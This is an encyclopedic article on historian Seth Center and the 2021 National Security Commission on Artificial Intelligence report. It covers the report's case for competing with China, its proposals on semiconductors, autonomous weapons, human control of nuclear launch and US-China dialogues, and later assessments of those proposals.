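# Seth Center and the National Security Commission on Artificial Intelligence: the 2021 Final Report and the Diplomacy That Followed

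## 2018 to 2021: the commission and Center's part in it

Seth Center is an American historian and national security official. He was a senior advisor to the National Security Commission on Artificial Intelligence (NSCAI), a temporary federal body that advised the President and Congress from 2019 to 2021 on what AI meant for American security. According to his official biography, he led the writing of the commission's final report, which came out in March 2021 and treated AI as part of a long rivalry with China. He later worked on technology diplomacy at the State Department and co-led the first talks between the American and Chinese governments on AI risk. Fifteen commissioners had to agree to the final report, so it is unclear how much of it reflects Center's own views.

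### The commission

The idea for a national AI commission came from the House of Representatives, where Elise Stefanik, a New York Republican, introduced a bill to create one on 20 March 2018. She recalled this two and a half years later at a House Armed Services Committee hearing, *Interim Review of the National Security Commission on Artificial Intelligence Effort* (2021). Congress included a commission in Section 1051 of the National Defense Authorization Act for fiscal year 2019, and it came into being on 13 August 2018. Its job was to consider how the United States could advance AI, machine learning and "associated technologies" to meet its security and defense needs. The preface to NSCAI's *Final Report* lists the topics this covered, including competitiveness, research funding, the workforce, the risks of military use, ethics and data standards.

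Congress appointed twelve of the fifteen members, the secretary of defense two and the secretary of commerce one, according to HSToday, a homeland security news site. Eric Schmidt, the former chief executive of Google, was chair, and Robert Work, a former deputy secretary of defense, was vice chair. (NSCAI's *Interim Report and Third Quarter Recommendations* (2020) uses the heading "Co-Chairs" in its opening letter but lists Work as vice chairman.) Several of the other members came from big technology companies: Safra Catz ran Oracle, Andy Jassy ran Amazon's cloud business, Andrew Moore headed AI at Google's cloud division and Eric Horvitz was Microsoft's chief scientist. Mignon Clyburn had spent nine years on the Federal Communications Commission, and Gilman Louie had founded In-Q-Tel, the intelligence agencies' venture capital firm.

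C4ISRNET's *Is $10 million and 22 months enough to shape the future* (2019) gave the commission's budget as $10 million and its original end date as October 2020, with a first report due in February 2019. The commissioners did not start work until March 2019, a month after the first report was due. They delivered the final report in March 2021, and the commission closed on 1 October 2021.

### How the report came together

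After a first report in July 2019, the commissioners sent Congress NSCAI's *Interim Report* (2019) in November. It contained 27 initial judgments, seven principles and five "lines of effort": research, the use of AI in national security missions, talent, the protection of American technological advantages, and cooperation with other countries. The commissioners wrote that they could not yet make final recommendations or rank investments, but they had already concluded, "We are in a strategic competition. AI will be at the center." Strategic competition here means a long rivalry between states for military, economic and political advantage, short of war. The commissioners also conceded that the American and Chinese research communities depended heavily on each other, and they wanted any restrictions to be narrow and aimed at specific threats.

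From then on, the commission published recommendations every quarter instead of saving them for the end. In the first quarter of 2020, it proposed doubling federal spending on non-defense AI research and piloting a National AI Research Resource, which would give academics the computing power and data that large companies already had. The second set, in July, included a civilian digital reserve and a Digital Service Academy, a school like West Point for government technologists. The third, in October, contained 66 recommendations and also served as the second interim report.

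At a September 2020 hearing, the House Armed Services Committee members responsible for the subject said the House version of the next defense bill had 11 provisions that came from the commission's first-quarter recommendations, most of them about the AI workforce. Congress had enacted a number of the commission's proposals by the time the commissioners voted on the final report.

In the preface to the NSCAI report, the commissioners name transparency as one of their two guiding principles. They report holding five public plenary sessions, with about 15 hours of deliberation, and posting more than 700 pages of draft material for comment. The law required some of this openness. The Electronic Privacy Information Center, a civil liberties group, sued in September 2019 after the commission refused to give it records, and in June 2020 a federal district court ruled that the commission had to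 hold open meetings and make its records public.

The commission also asked for outside views. Respondents to its May 2020 call included three organizations that work on catastrophic risk and AI safety: the Global Catastrophic Risk Institute, the Future of Life Institute and the Center for Human-Compatible AI. They submitted a joint paper, *Comments on the National Security Implications of Artificial Intelligence and Associated Technologies* (2020). NSCAI's *Draft Final Report* (2021), available to the public in January 2021, already had "Defending America in the AI Era" as its first part and a chapter on autonomous weapons.

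The commissioners approved the final version at a virtual public meeting on 1 March 2021. Datanami's *National Security Commission on AI Releases Final Report to Congress* (2021), which reprints the commission's press release, describes the vote as unanimous. VentureBeat's *National Security Commission on Artificial Intelligence issues report* adds that Moore and Horvitz abstained on chapters 2 and 11 because of perceived conflicts of interest. The two accounts are compatible, since an abstention is not a vote against. The 756-page report has 16 chapters, each with a matching "blueprint for action" that turns the chapter's conclusions into detailed steps for Congress and the executive branch, sometimes including draft text for laws and executive orders.

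### Center on the staff

The staff list at the back of the NSCAI's November 2019 interim report includes Center. He had left the White House earlier that year and the commission had started in March, so he must have joined between March and November. Neither the list nor his biographies give a more exact date.

NSCAI's *Final Report* lists Center as one of two senior advisors, along with Robert Nelson. A small executive staff under Yll Bajraktari, the executive director, was above them. The report lists another 29 people under "research and analysis" and close to sixty more under "outside contributors". Some of the staff were civilian and military personnel on loan from government departments, which Bajraktari thanks in *Letter from the Executive Director*.

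The statement that Center "led the writing" of the report comes from his official biography. Sunnylands' *Dr. Seth Center* and Constellation Research's *Seth Center* repeat it word for word, and OpenSanctions' *Seth Center*, an entry in a database of public officials, traces the text to the State Department's website. They all copy one statement that his employer published, so they do not confirm each other. The statement is still probably right, because dozens of former colleagues could have objected to it and Center had drafted strategy documents before.

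As leader of the writing, Center may have drafted whole chapters, or he may mostly have edited the research teams' material into a single voice. The staff lists, the preface and the biographies do not connect any chapter or passage with a particular writer. Much of the content was older than the final draft. José-Marie Griffiths, the commissioner in charge of workforce questions, told the House Armed Services Committee in September 2020 that her team had held 11 working groups and interviewed more than 150 experts. Whoever wrote up the proposals on talent was working from that material. A sentence in the final report is therefore weak evidence of what Center himself believed, though it is good evidence of what the fifteen commissioners would sign.

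Center has a doctorate in diplomatic history from the University of Virginia. He worked as a historian at the State Department, where his subjects included the Iraq War and the organization of American diplomacy, and moved to the National Security Council staff in the fall of 2016 to document the Obama administration's main security initiatives. From 2017 to 2019 he was the council's director for National Security Strategy and History. He helped "conceptualize and write" the 2017 National Security Strategy, according to the Center for Strategic and International Studies (CSIS), a Washington research institute. CSIS hired him in 2019 to run its Project on History and Strategy, and he seems to have continued that work alongside his work for the commission. *After Disruption*, which he compiled with Bates, contains essays by seven historians on how international orders have changed after wars,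 revolutions and pandemics. It dates from the Covid-19 pandemic, when he was already on the commission's staff.

### *Tech-Politik*

The best evidence of Center's own thinking in this period is *Tech-Politik*, a 2019 CSIS policy brief he wrote with Emma Bates, a research associate on the same project. No commission had to approve it, and a note at the end attributes its views solely to Center and Bates. It is still not quite a personal statement, because it was co-written and grew out of private roundtables in fall 2019 with five historians, whose research supplies most of the case studies.

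Center and Bates share much of the commission's initial view. They call technology the "most complicated and central challenge" of the competition between the United States and China, and they see a realistic prospect that the United States will fall behind in fields that matter for defense. China had gained ground through central planning, heavy state spending and the purchase or theft of foreign intellectual property, while American federal support for research had been declining since before the end of the Cold War. Unlike much Washington writing on the subject, they treat historical analogies as at least as useful for showing how the present rivalry differs from past ones as for showing how it resembles them.

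Center and Bates first argue that the usual account of the "Sputnik moment" is wrong. In that account, the Soviet satellite of 1957 shocked Americans into a golden age of publicly funded science, and a similar shock from China might do the same again. But both countries had announced that they would launch a satellite within the year. The United States could have launched one a year before the Soviets if President Eisenhower had made it a priority, and American missile programs were ahead of anything Sputnik demonstrated. Officials regretted the propaganda loss but did not conclude that the Soviets had gained a decisive advantage, and Eisenhower complained that "one had only to say 'moon' or 'missile' and everyone went berserk." On this reading, Sputnik was above all a political crisis for Eisenhower, who was already dealing with a recession, a health crisis and the forced integration of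 a school in Little Rock, and whose opponents could now blame his thrift for a Soviet win.

Federal funding for research also predates Sputnik. As World War II ended, Vannevar Bush, who had run the government's wartime research office, proposed continued federal support for science. Congress created the National Science Foundation (NSF), the main civilian funder of basic research, in 1950, after five years of argument over patents, the geographic spread of grants, the place of the social sciences and who would control the new body. The NSF's 1952 budget was $3.5 million, barely enough to pay its staff. The defense budget was approaching $50 billion, and the Defense Department spent $1 billion of that on research, 90 percent of all federal research money.

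The early Cold War alone did not persuade Congress to spend more on science education. The chairman of the House Appropriations Committee was among those who saw the NSF's education programs as a "federal takeover" of local schools. According to the CSIS brief, a 1955 NSF study called *Soviet Professional Manpower* changed minds in Congress by showing how many scientists and engineers the Soviets were training. Congress then gave the foundation $40 million and raised its education budget eightfold, all before Sputnik. By the time Sputnik launched, the student loans and fellowships of the National Defense Education Act of 1958 were also mostly drafted and NASA existed "in almost all but name", so the launch gave people who had proposals ready a chance to get them adopted.

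This resembles the commission's later method of quarterly memos, tables of figures and draft bills. But Congress had asked for regular reports before Center arrived, and no source credits him with the approach.

Silicon Valley also grew with government money, despite its reputation for founders in garages who want nothing from the government. Lockheed Martin, a defense contractor, was its largest employer from the mid-1950s to the late 1980s, and a grant from the NSF and the Pentagon's research agency supported the research behind Google's original search engine. Washington paid, but universities and private firms chose what to work on, which set the system apart from the Soviet one.

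The Soviet Union did the opposite, and the paper warns against assuming that it was bound to fail. By 1991 it had the largest scientific community in the world. Central control worked well for mathematics, geology and rockets, but it also let the state make very large mistakes that nobody could undo, such as banning genetic research in 1948 and deciding in the 1960s to copy an IBM computer instead of continuing its own broad research. The Soviet Union was too poor to afford many such mistakes. China differs in two ways. It has a dynamic economy and might be able to afford "huge mistakes and still achieve equally huge successes". It had also, by some measures, been the largest scientific partner of the United States for decades, whereas Soviet and American scientists had little contact.

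Center and Bates also examine a case from outside the Cold War, the cooperation between Germany and the Soviet Union between the world wars. The Versailles treaty had disarmed Germany, and the Soviets wanted German technology and capital. The two states, though ideological enemies, built aircraft, tanks and chemical weapons together on Soviet soil and trained each other's officers. About 255 German firms did business there that the treaty forbade. As many as 55 percent of Soviet tanks depended on German parts, and in 15 years the Soviets went from making no aircraft to having the largest air force in the world. Britain and France were reluctant to confront either side. Center and Bates draw two warnings from this. A state may arm a future enemy for near-term gain, and shutting several countries out of the international order gives them a reason to help each other in ways that outsiders can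 hardly police.

In their policy conclusions, they write that "throwing money at the problem" is underrated, as long as the spending stays decentralized. But they say the reason to fund science is that it strengthens the economy. They do not believe that the American space program won the Cold War, and they concede that Eisenhower's fear of overspending might have looked wise if the 1958 recession had lasted longer. Schmidt and Work also cite Eisenhower in the final report's *Letter from the Chair and Vice Chair*, but they use his $10 billion commitment to the interstate highways to argue against worries about deficits.

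The last conclusion, that "ideology is not everything", is mainly about third countries, although Center's later work can make it sound like an argument for talking to Beijing. Center and Bates observe that liberal democracies were accepting Chinese investment and technology, and the political leverage that came with them, even though their leaders did not want to live in a Chinese-led order. They write that working with a rising adversary "may not be an irrational decision" for a state with several strong motives, and they advise Washington to expect such behavior to go on "far longer than seems rational".

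## March 2021: the report's case for competing with China

The Final Report covers AI in warfare, intelligence, research and law enforcement, and it often refers to China. According to Inside Defense, a trade publication, most of the findings and recommendations come "through the lens of competition with China." The opening letter by Schmidt and Work gives the shortest version of the reasoning, and chapter 9, which begins the half of the report called "Winning the Technology Competition", gives the fullest.

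### The argument

The commissioners start from the claim that AI is a source of national power. NSCAI's *Final Report Executive Summary* calls AI "the quintessential 'dual-use' technology" because a machine that can perceive, evaluate and act faster than a person is useful to both armies and businesses. The commissioners put at least as much weight on the economy as on weapons. They write in chapter 9 that the country with the most productive economy will lead the world, and the NSCAI draft of January 2021 adds that a productive economy will increasingly depend on AI. The draft also describes a feedback loop in which more users produce more data, which improves the algorithms and attracts more users, until a few companies dominate. If those companies were Chinese, Beijing could collect data on people in other countries and put pressure on their governments.

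The report then argues that China is close behind the United States in AI. Schmidt and Work call China "an AI peer in many areas and an AI leader in some applications", and they take seriously its ambition to become the world's AI leader within a decade. NSCAI's *A Strategy for Competition and Cooperation*, the web version of chapter 9, is more measured. It says the United States was still ahead on the leading indexes of AI progress, but the gap was closing and China had "a reasonable chance" of overtaking it in the coming decade.

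The evidence for this was uneven. The notes to the January draft cite China's 2017 plan to lead the world in AI by 2030, its first place in papers accepted at a major AI conference in 2019, and a forecast by the Allen Institute for AI that China would overtake the United States in the most-cited papers by 2025. This evidence is reasonable, although conference papers are a rough measure of national power. But the draft's introduction cites only one article, which Eric Schmidt co-wrote, for the claim that China was already a peer.

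After listing China's research papers, venture capital and 5G networks, the commissioners write that none of it would worry them on security grounds if China were not "led by a single-party authoritarian regime that threatens American interests." Much of the argument depends on this claim, which also links it to what Schmidt and Work call a "values competition" between democratic and authoritarian ways of using AI. They describe China's use of AI for surveillance and repression as a "chilling precedent". In the draft, the commissioners concede that technology has no ideology and that more than half of the world's advanced democracies also use AI surveillance. In their view, democratic and authoritarian uses differ in their purpose and in the rules that govern them.

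The commissioners also find that the U.S. government is "not organizing or investing to win". Federal spending on research and development had fallen from a peak of over 2 percent of GDP in the 1970s to 0.7 percent in 2018. Officials talked about a global competition for talent while the government tightened visas for skilled workers. Several White House offices shared responsibility for technology, and only the president and vice president could settle disputes between them. The commissioners conclude that the market will not fix these problems and that government, industry, universities and allies all have to act. They say this does not mean copying China with a state-directed economy or a five-year plan.

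### The demands

The commissioners proposed a Technology Competitiveness Council in the White House to coordinate technology policy. The vice president would chair it, and a new assistant to the president would run it day to day. The existing councils for security, economics and science would stay, and the new one would reconcile their priorities and write a National Technology Strategy.

The largest research figure is the $40 billion that Schmidt and Work call "a modest down payment". It appears to be the sum of two annual targets reported by the American Institute of Physics: $32 billion for non-defense AI research by 2026 and $8 billion for the Defense Department by 2025. The non-defense budget was to double every year, which implies about $2 billion in 2022. A new National Technology Foundation would distribute part of the money. MeriTalk's *NSCAI Proposes Doubling Annual AI R&D Funding*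 shows that the $32 billion target was already in the draft, and notes that it would bring federal spending on AI research close to that on biomedical research. Schmidt and Work expected the whole program, including digital infrastructure, to cost hundreds of billions of dollars.

The commissioners wanted the Defense Department and the intelligence agencies to be "AI-ready" by 2025. The military would need common digital infrastructure, a workforce that understands software, faster purchasing and new ways of fighting, and it would have to give up weapons unsuited to AI-enabled war. The commissioners warned that the armed forces could otherwise lose their technical advantage within a decade. Schmidt and Work saw the shortage of skilled people as the greatest obstacle, so the commissioners also asked Congress to fund thousands of fellowships and make visas and green cards easier for skilled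 immigrants to get.

### Chips and the 110 miles

The most concrete part of the case is about hardware. Schmidt and Work write that a single plant makes the vast majority of cutting-edge chips, and that only 110 miles of water separate it from "our principal strategic competitor". The plant is in Taiwan, home of the Taiwan Semiconductor Manufacturing Corporation (TSMC), and the competitor is China. A blockade, an invasion or an earthquake could cut off the chips that American companies and weapons need. As a small example, they mention a recent chip shortage that had cost one American carmaker an estimated $2.5 billion.

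"A single plant" is an exaggeration, in a passage where they say they do not want to overstate the danger. According to the draft's chapter on chips, TSMC and South Korea's Samsung were both making the most advanced generation at the time. The broader point is better supported. The draft cites projections that about 90 percent of high-volume, leading-edge production would soon be in East Asia, and that the American share of all chip making would drop from 40 percent in the 1990s to 8 percent by 2022. Intel, the main American manufacturer, was on course to be at least two generations behind the leaders.

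Schmidt and Work wanted "perhaps $35 billion" in federal investment and incentives to bring chip making back to the United States. According to the draft, companies had gone elsewhere because American incentives lowered the cost of a new factory by 10 to 15 percent, while those in South Korea, Taiwan and Singapore lowered it by 25 to 30 percent. The commissioners proposed a 40 percent refundable tax credit, also open to firms from allied countries, and about $12 billion over five years for research.

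The commissioners also wanted the United States to stay at least two generations ahead of China in chipmaking. The country had long held such a lead without making it a goal, and keeping it meant slowing China's progress as well as building at home. They therefore proposed coordinating with allies on export controls for the machines that make advanced chips. They argued in the draft that controls can slow a rival's attempt to build its own industry, as American restrictions on jet engine technology had done to China for nearly 30 years. Schmidt favored focusing on hardware because he thought that algorithms would inevitably cross borders and that equipment exports were much easier to control, according to Axios' *China will dominate AI unless U.S. invests more, commission warns* (2021).

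### Where the commissioners limited the rivalry

The commissioners favored "targeted disentanglement", which would separate the United States and China only in sectors that matter for security. They did not want decoupling, a general cutting of trade, supply and research ties. South China Morning Post's *US must face artificial intelligence competition from China* reported their view that decoupling would deprive American universities and companies of scarce talent, efficient supply chains, and access to markets and capital. The commissioners also saw value in joint AI projects that would benefit humanity.

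Schmidt and Work make a similar exception in their letter. They want the United States to "race together with partners" on goals such as discovering vaccines, and to win only the part of the competition that intensifies the strategic rivalry with China. It is unclear whether "partners" includes China.

The limit on decoupling also constrains policy less than it seems to. All AI runs on chips, so decoupling only in advanced chips still affects the whole Chinese AI industry. *U.S.-China Technological "Decoupling"* (Bateman 2022) described a partial decoupling as "well underway" by April 2022. Bateman thought Washington was more likely to do too much than too little.

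### The draft, the final text and Center's brief

Chapter 9 hardly changed between the January 2021 draft and the final report in March. The assessment of China, the warning about severing ties and the plan for a council are nearly word for word the same. The final version added a sentence setting "long-term, overall U.S. leadership in technology" as the goal of the national strategy. The draft had listed what the strategy should contain but had not stated its goal.

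The opening pages changed more. The draft's introduction ends with a warning that "a competitor" is determined to surpass the United States, and the final executive summary names China in the same place. The draft predicts an advantage for whoever turns AI into applications first. The executive summary makes the stronger claim that advances in AI "build on themselves and confer significant first-mover advantages", which implies that a country that falls behind may not be able to catch up. In January the commissioners had called AI a very different kind of general-purpose technology from electricity but thought the moment was similar, whereas in March they wrote that AI was "not even comparable" to electricity.

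Some of this is close to Center and Bates's 2019 CSIS brief. They wrote there that no perfect analogy captures the contest with China, and the commission's executive summary opens by stating that "no comfortable historical reference" captures the impact of AI. Like the brief, the draft contrasts Chinese and Soviet ties to American science, and both texts call for much more federal money.

Center and Bates differed from the commissioners on how to spend the money and how alarmed to be. They wanted Washington to provide the money and then get "out of the way", while the commissioners wrote in the draft that "a fully-distributed approach is not a winning strategy" and asked for a mix of public and private direction. Center and Bates also hoped that a longer historical view would "drain some of the alarmism" from debates about a rival's progress, but the commissioners were trying to raise the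 alarm.

The clearest conflict is over Cold War history. The draft's chapter on talent says the National Defense Education Act of 1958, a response to Sputnik, helped America win the space race and played an important part in its Cold War victory. Center and Bates had disputed that story and thought the Soviet system would have collapsed regardless of American scientific progress. If Center led the writing, he let through a version of history he had earlier tried to correct. The simplest explanation is that he was writing for the commission, which needed an encouraging precedent for a second such act.

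### Objections to the race

Hendrix (2021), in *AI and National Security*, interviewed one of the report's most thorough critics, Lucy Suchman, an anthropologist and professor emerita at Lancaster University. In an essay for the AI Now Institute, which studies the social effects of AI, Suchman had listed six premises she thought the commissioners took for granted. One was that security comes from military dominance, which in turn comes from AI. She found it odd to describe the United States as vulnerable when it already spent as much on defense as the next ten countries together and had roughly 800 bases around the world.

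She objected mainly to the idea of an arms race. She said that talk of arms races, and the investments that follow from it, produce them, though people speak as if they occurred naturally. Once a government believes it is in a race, spending looks necessary and nobody asks how the two sides might de-escalate. She saw the same pattern in how the commissioners took each limitation of AI as a reason to invest more in it.

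Suchman also doubted that the commission was independent. Besides the technology executives, its members came from the defense and intelligence agencies and from universities with large Pentagon contracts. She allowed that they had relevant expertise, but said they also had a "vested interest" in more money for AI. The commission had itself recognized part of this problem. Moore and Horvitz abstained on two chapters, including Chapter 11, which contains the $32 billion target and a plan for a national research infrastructure that includes cloud computing, a service both men's employers sold. The members' interest in the conclusion is a good reason to check the evidence carefully, especially where the chair's own article is the source, though it does not make the argument wrong.

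Suchman's point about arms races is harder to test. Beijing published its plan for AI leadership in 2017, before Congress created the commission, so the commissioners did not create the rivalry, though they may have made it worse. *How Silicon Valley sold Washington an AI race*, published in spring 2026 by Transformer, an online publication on AI policy, provides a small piece of evidence that they did. Samm Sacks, a China specialist at the research institute New America, was at a conference in Shanghai in summer 2025 when the Trump administration published an AI plan whose opening declared a race for global dominance. A Chinese participant remarked that this made things very hard for people in China who were arguing for safety guardrails. This is only one remark, and it concerns a different document, but it describes the effect that Suchman's argument predicts.

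The same article gives many examples of companies promoting the race for their own benefit. Mark Zuckerberg told the Senate in 2018 that restricting facial recognition would let Chinese competitors get ahead. Sam Altman of OpenAI told intelligence officials in 2017 that China had started an "AGI Manhattan Project", a crash program to build artificial general intelligence, or AI that can match people across most tasks. He asked for billions in public money, and one official concluded that the story was a sales pitch. Transformer discloses that its main funder also supported two of the research institutes that shaped the Biden administration's policy on China.

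The article also argues that Washington has misread what Beijing wants. China's main AI strategy, AI+, aims to spread AI through industry to help the economy and cope with an aging population. It does not mention AGI, and Chinese planners compare AI to electricity and the steam engine. This is a serious objection to the view that the two countries are racing to build AGI first. It is a weaker objection to the commissioners' case in 2021, which was mostly about who would apply AI more widely in the economy and the armed forces. A Chinese program to put AI into every industry is roughly what they were worried about. But the article does count against their decision to drop the comparison with electricity and stress first-mover advantages, because coming second is much less of a disadvantage if AI is more like electricity.

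### The replies

The commissioners do not seem to have answered Suchman directly. Judging by their earlier statements, they would probably have said that the rivalry was coming anyway and the United States could only choose whether to prepare. Schmidt and Work wrote that Americans should "embrace" the competition because it would speed up innovation. At the meeting that approved the report, Schmidt said there was "every reason to think that the competition with China will increase", according to VentureBeat.

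Work appealed to a "powerful bipartisan consensus to win the technology competition," as quoted by WestExec, a Washington consulting firm. That consensus existed and helps explain why Congress was receptive, but members of both parties could share a mistaken premise. Outside supporters mostly praised the plan's thoroughness. *A Solid Plan to Compete with China in Artificial Intelligence* (2021), from the Washington defense research institute CNAS, called it concrete and comprehensive and welcomed it as the start of a national strategy for all technology. This praise answers people who thought the government had no plan, but it doesn't address Suchman's objection to the goal.

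### How the demands and forecasts held up

The commissioners got most of what they wanted on chips. When they finished the draft, Congress had authorized programs to support chip making but had not funded them. It later passed the CHIPS and Science Act of 2022, which American Affairs describes as aimed at technologies central to American strategic advantage, "most notably, semiconductors". In October 2022 the Biden administration restricted China's access to advanced chips and the equipment to make them. According to Transformer, WIRED linked Jason Matheny, one of the fifteen commissioners, and other officials to those controls. SCSP, the private body that Schmidt set up to continue the commission's work, is not a neutral judge, but it credits two administrations and Congress with having "averted crises that were decades in the making" in chips, networks and AI.

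The agreement on chips has since weakened. David Sacks, who was President Trump's AI adviser, argued that it was better for Chinese AI to run on American chips than for China to learn to make its own. Nvidia, the leading designer of AI chips, called export controls "misguided". Both say they want America to win, but the policy they favor is nearly the opposite of what the commissioners proposed.

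The report's other demands were less successful. Transformer's account of AI policy under Biden and Trump mentions no Technology Competitiveness Council, and the coordinating role in Trump's White House went to Sacks as "AI czar". The Pentagon's request for AI money rose from roughly $800 million in 2021 to $1.8 billion in 2024. These figures may not cover the same programs as the commissioners' $8 billion target for 2025, but the gap is too large for that difference to explain. The Defense Department was also supposed to be "AI-ready" by 2025, but the Trump administration's plan from that year still called for it to buy AI faster, which suggests that it had not met the goal.

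The forecast that China could take the lead within a decade runs until about 2031, so it is too early to call it wrong. At the end of 2026, American companies make the strongest publicly available models. The best Chinese models are some months behind, though they lead among open-weight models, which anyone can download and run. CSIS's *Tech Edge*, from January 2026, covers technology as a whole and finds that the United States invents but is slow to spread its inventions, while China dominates many of the underlying industries and increasingly produces original work.

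The January draft's prediction about private investment already looks mistaken. The commissioners wrote that even large technology firms could not be expected to match China's resources or make the investments needed to stay ahead, and this was a main reason they asked the government to spend so much. American companies have since put hundreds of billions of dollars into data centers. Microsoft alone invested $13 billion in OpenAI, while Zhipu AI, one of the better-known Chinese developers, raised about $2 billion from its funding rounds and stock market listing.

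## March 2021: what the report proposed on AI risk, allies and talks with Beijing

The final report also recommended that the State Department open two separate forums with China, press other nuclear powers to keep AI out of launch decisions, and build a technology coalition of democracies. Most of these proposals are in chapters 4, 9 and 15. Chapter 7, on testing, mostly concerns U.S. agencies, but it contains the commission's main account of when an AI system is safe enough to use.

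### Two forums with China

In its chapter 9 blueprint for action, NSCAI proposed a Comprehensive Science and Technology Dialogue, a regular high-level meeting between the US and Chinese governments on AI, biotechnology and any other technologies both sides agreed to add. The State Department would lead it, working closely with the White House Office of Science and Technology Policy. Officials would look for narrow areas of joint work on problems such as climate change, public health and natural disasters. They would also raise complaints about particular uses of technology and get used to dealing with each other.

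The Final Report suggested raising complaints about data sharing and privacy, supply chains, international standards and intellectual property, and it called for diplomats to draw up a roadmap with milestones for settling them. The joint projects would involve exchanging staff and sharing data, with reciprocal access. The examples do not include AI accidents, though talks on "international standards and norms" could have covered them. The commissioners did not expect the dialogue to settle every difference with China, and they wanted the United States to enter it "from a position of strength", after securing its allies' support.

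The Final Report proposed a separate Strategic Security Dialogue between the United States and China for military AI. The two governments would discuss how they test and use AI-enabled and autonomous weapons, and their military doctrines for them, to prevent misunderstandings that could escalate into a war neither side wanted. The United States already had a similar dialogue with Russia, which was mainly about nuclear arms but had recently taken up space and emerging technologies.

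The commissioners separated the two forums so that talks on escalation would be "insulated from political forces" in the wider relationship. If one forum handled everything, a dispute over patents could stop officials from discussing how to avoid a war. But the separation works only if both governments respect it, and China had resisted a security dialogue for nearly a decade. There was little evidence that Beijing was changing its mind. Over the previous year, Chinese experts had joined several unofficial meetings with American experts on the safety of military AI, which the commissioners took as a possible sign of interest in formal talks.

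### Autonomous weapons and nuclear launch

The military proposals are in chapter 4, *Autonomous Weapon Systems and Risks Associated with AI-Enabled Warfare*. The commissioners judged that armed forces can use autonomous weapons lawfully if the weapons are properly designed and tested and a human authorizes their use. A person could approve a target or a group of targets and let the system complete the attack. The system's surroundings would determine how often it should stop for further approval, so a weapon in a city might need more checks than one underwater. The commissioners thought that requiring approval for every step could lead commanders to use less precise, unguided weapons instead. They also hoped that better target recognition would save civilians. They cited a study which found that misidentified targets accounted for about half of the incidents in which American forces caused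 civilian casualties in Afghanistan.

A commentary in Just Security, an online journal of law and national security, argued that the commissioners could have examined the risk to civilians more closely. Because the user of an autonomous weapon does not choose the specific target, the unpredictability that the commissioners treated mainly as a cause of escalation also endangers anyone nearby.

The commissioners opposed a global treaty banning autonomous weapons for three reasons. States had been discussing the subject at the United Nations since 2014 without agreeing on a definition. Nobody could verify compliance, because inspectors would need access to the weapons' code at short notice and governments would refuse. Russia and China would probably not keep their promises, while democracies would. The commission added that if allies joined a ban without the United States, American and allied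 forces would find it harder to fight together.

The objection about verification is the strongest of these. The lack of a definition is a weaker objection, because the Pentagon had used its own definitions since 2012, when it began requiring senior officials to approve lethal autonomous weapons before development and again before fielding.

The commissioners wrote that a binding ban was "not currently" in the United States' interest, but they left room for rules on specific technologies if states could verify them. They asked the Defense and Energy departments to work on ways of checking compliance, such as weapons that keep authenticated records for inspectors to examine. The Arms Control Association's *AI Commission Warns of Escalatory Dangers* slightly overstated their position when it reported that they had ruled out American adherence to any binding ban.

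The Final Report proposed that the United States declare publicly that only humans can authorize a nuclear strike, which was already its policy, and press Russia and China to do the same. AI could still help with early warning. Russia had reportedly once installed a "dead hand" system to automate launch authorization, and Chinese participants in unofficial talks had been hesitant to say that Beijing would make such a commitment. If both countries refused, the United States was to organize an international campaign condemning them.

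The commissioners admitted that nobody could verify this promise either. They thought it would help anyway, because a country that is confident its rivals have not automated their launch decisions has less reason to automate its own. They were describing what game theorists call an assurance game, in which each side prefers to hold back as long as the other does too. The commissioners called it a "classic prisoner's dilemma", but in a prisoner's dilemma each side does better by defecting whatever the other does, so reassurance gives neither side a reason to hold back.

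That is a plausible description of nuclear launch, where a malfunction could destroy the country that built the system. It is less plausible for drones and missiles, where a faster weapon may be an advantage whatever the other side has. The commissioners supported one unverifiable commitment and rejected the other, and this difference explains why better than verification does. It also helped that the United States would give up nothing by making the nuclear promise. The commissioners conceded in an endnote that some leaders might automate launches because they trust machines more than their subordinates, and that a political agreement would probably not change this.

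The commissioners hoped the security dialogues would lead to confidence-building measures, steps rivals take to make their behavior more predictable. One was an "international autonomous incidents agreement", modeled on the 1972 Incidents at Sea Agreement between the United States and the Soviet Union. It would set rules for encounters between autonomous military systems. Another was to build "automated escalation tripwires" into weapons, so that a conflict could not escalate past certain points without a human decision. The NSCAI draft of January 2021 already contained both in almost the same words.

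### "Justified confidence" and the three institutes

The phrase "justified confidence" comes from an international engineering standard, according to NSCAI's *Establishing Justified Confidence in AI Systems*, the published summary of chapter 7. Under the standard, people need grounds for confidence before they depend on a system, and the more they depend on it, the stronger those grounds must be. Users need evidence that the system will work as intended in their situation, not that it is safe in all circumstances, and they have to decide how much risk to accept.

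The commissioners thought this evidence was often missing. AI systems tend to fail near the limits of what they can do, and those limits are hard to predict. Attackers can fool them, and people trust them too much or too little. Testing methods designed for older systems could not provide enough assurance, so the commissioners called for "an entirely new type" of testing. They also wanted more research on making AI systems robust and easier to interpret, designs that limit the damage when one component fails, and a full-time senior official for responsible AI in every national security department and armed service.

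This is hard to reconcile with chapter 4, where the commissioners judged that existing Pentagon procedures could ensure that autonomous weapons were safe and reliable. They may have meant mainly the legal reviews and approvals, since chapter 4 refers readers to chapter 7 for improvements in testing. But an official who approves a weapon has to rely on the test results, so if the tests were inadequate, the commissioners were too confident in the procedures.

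The commission also had a practical reason to care about reliability, writing that if AI systems kept failing, leaders would not adopt them and Congress would not fund them. FedScoop's *In final report, commission makes plea for DOD to field AI fast* presented speed as the message of the whole report. Chapter 7 is compatible with that reading, because better testing would let the military use more AI. A later National Academies study for the Air Force quoted the commission on the need for assurance and also noted how slowly the service was adopting AI.

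The Future of Life Institute, the Center for Human-Compatible AI and the Global Catastrophic Risk Institute were more worried about the race itself. In their September 2020 comment to the commission, they wrote that great power competition "cannot be the sole focus" of American thinking about AI and security, and warned that a single-minded pursuit of technological advantage could make the country less safe.

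The final report includes a fair amount of what the institutes asked for in their comment. The commissioners recommended official talks with competitors, human control over nuclear weapons, measures against rapid escalation and more money for research on reliable AI. This overlap doesn't show that the comment influenced the commissioners. The institutes' request for a body of experts to brief the government on AI ethics endorsed one of the commission's own earlier proposals. Chapter 4 cites a January 2021 paper by Michael Horowitz and Paul Scharre for the incidents agreement.

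The institutes had asked for frequent dialogues dedicated to AI safety, some between officials and some including outside experts, to share information and build trust. The commissioners instead assigned weapons safety to the Strategic Security Dialogue and gave the science dialogue a broad agenda that did not mention safety. That left no obvious place to discuss failures in civilian AI, although the institutes had specifically warned about power grids.

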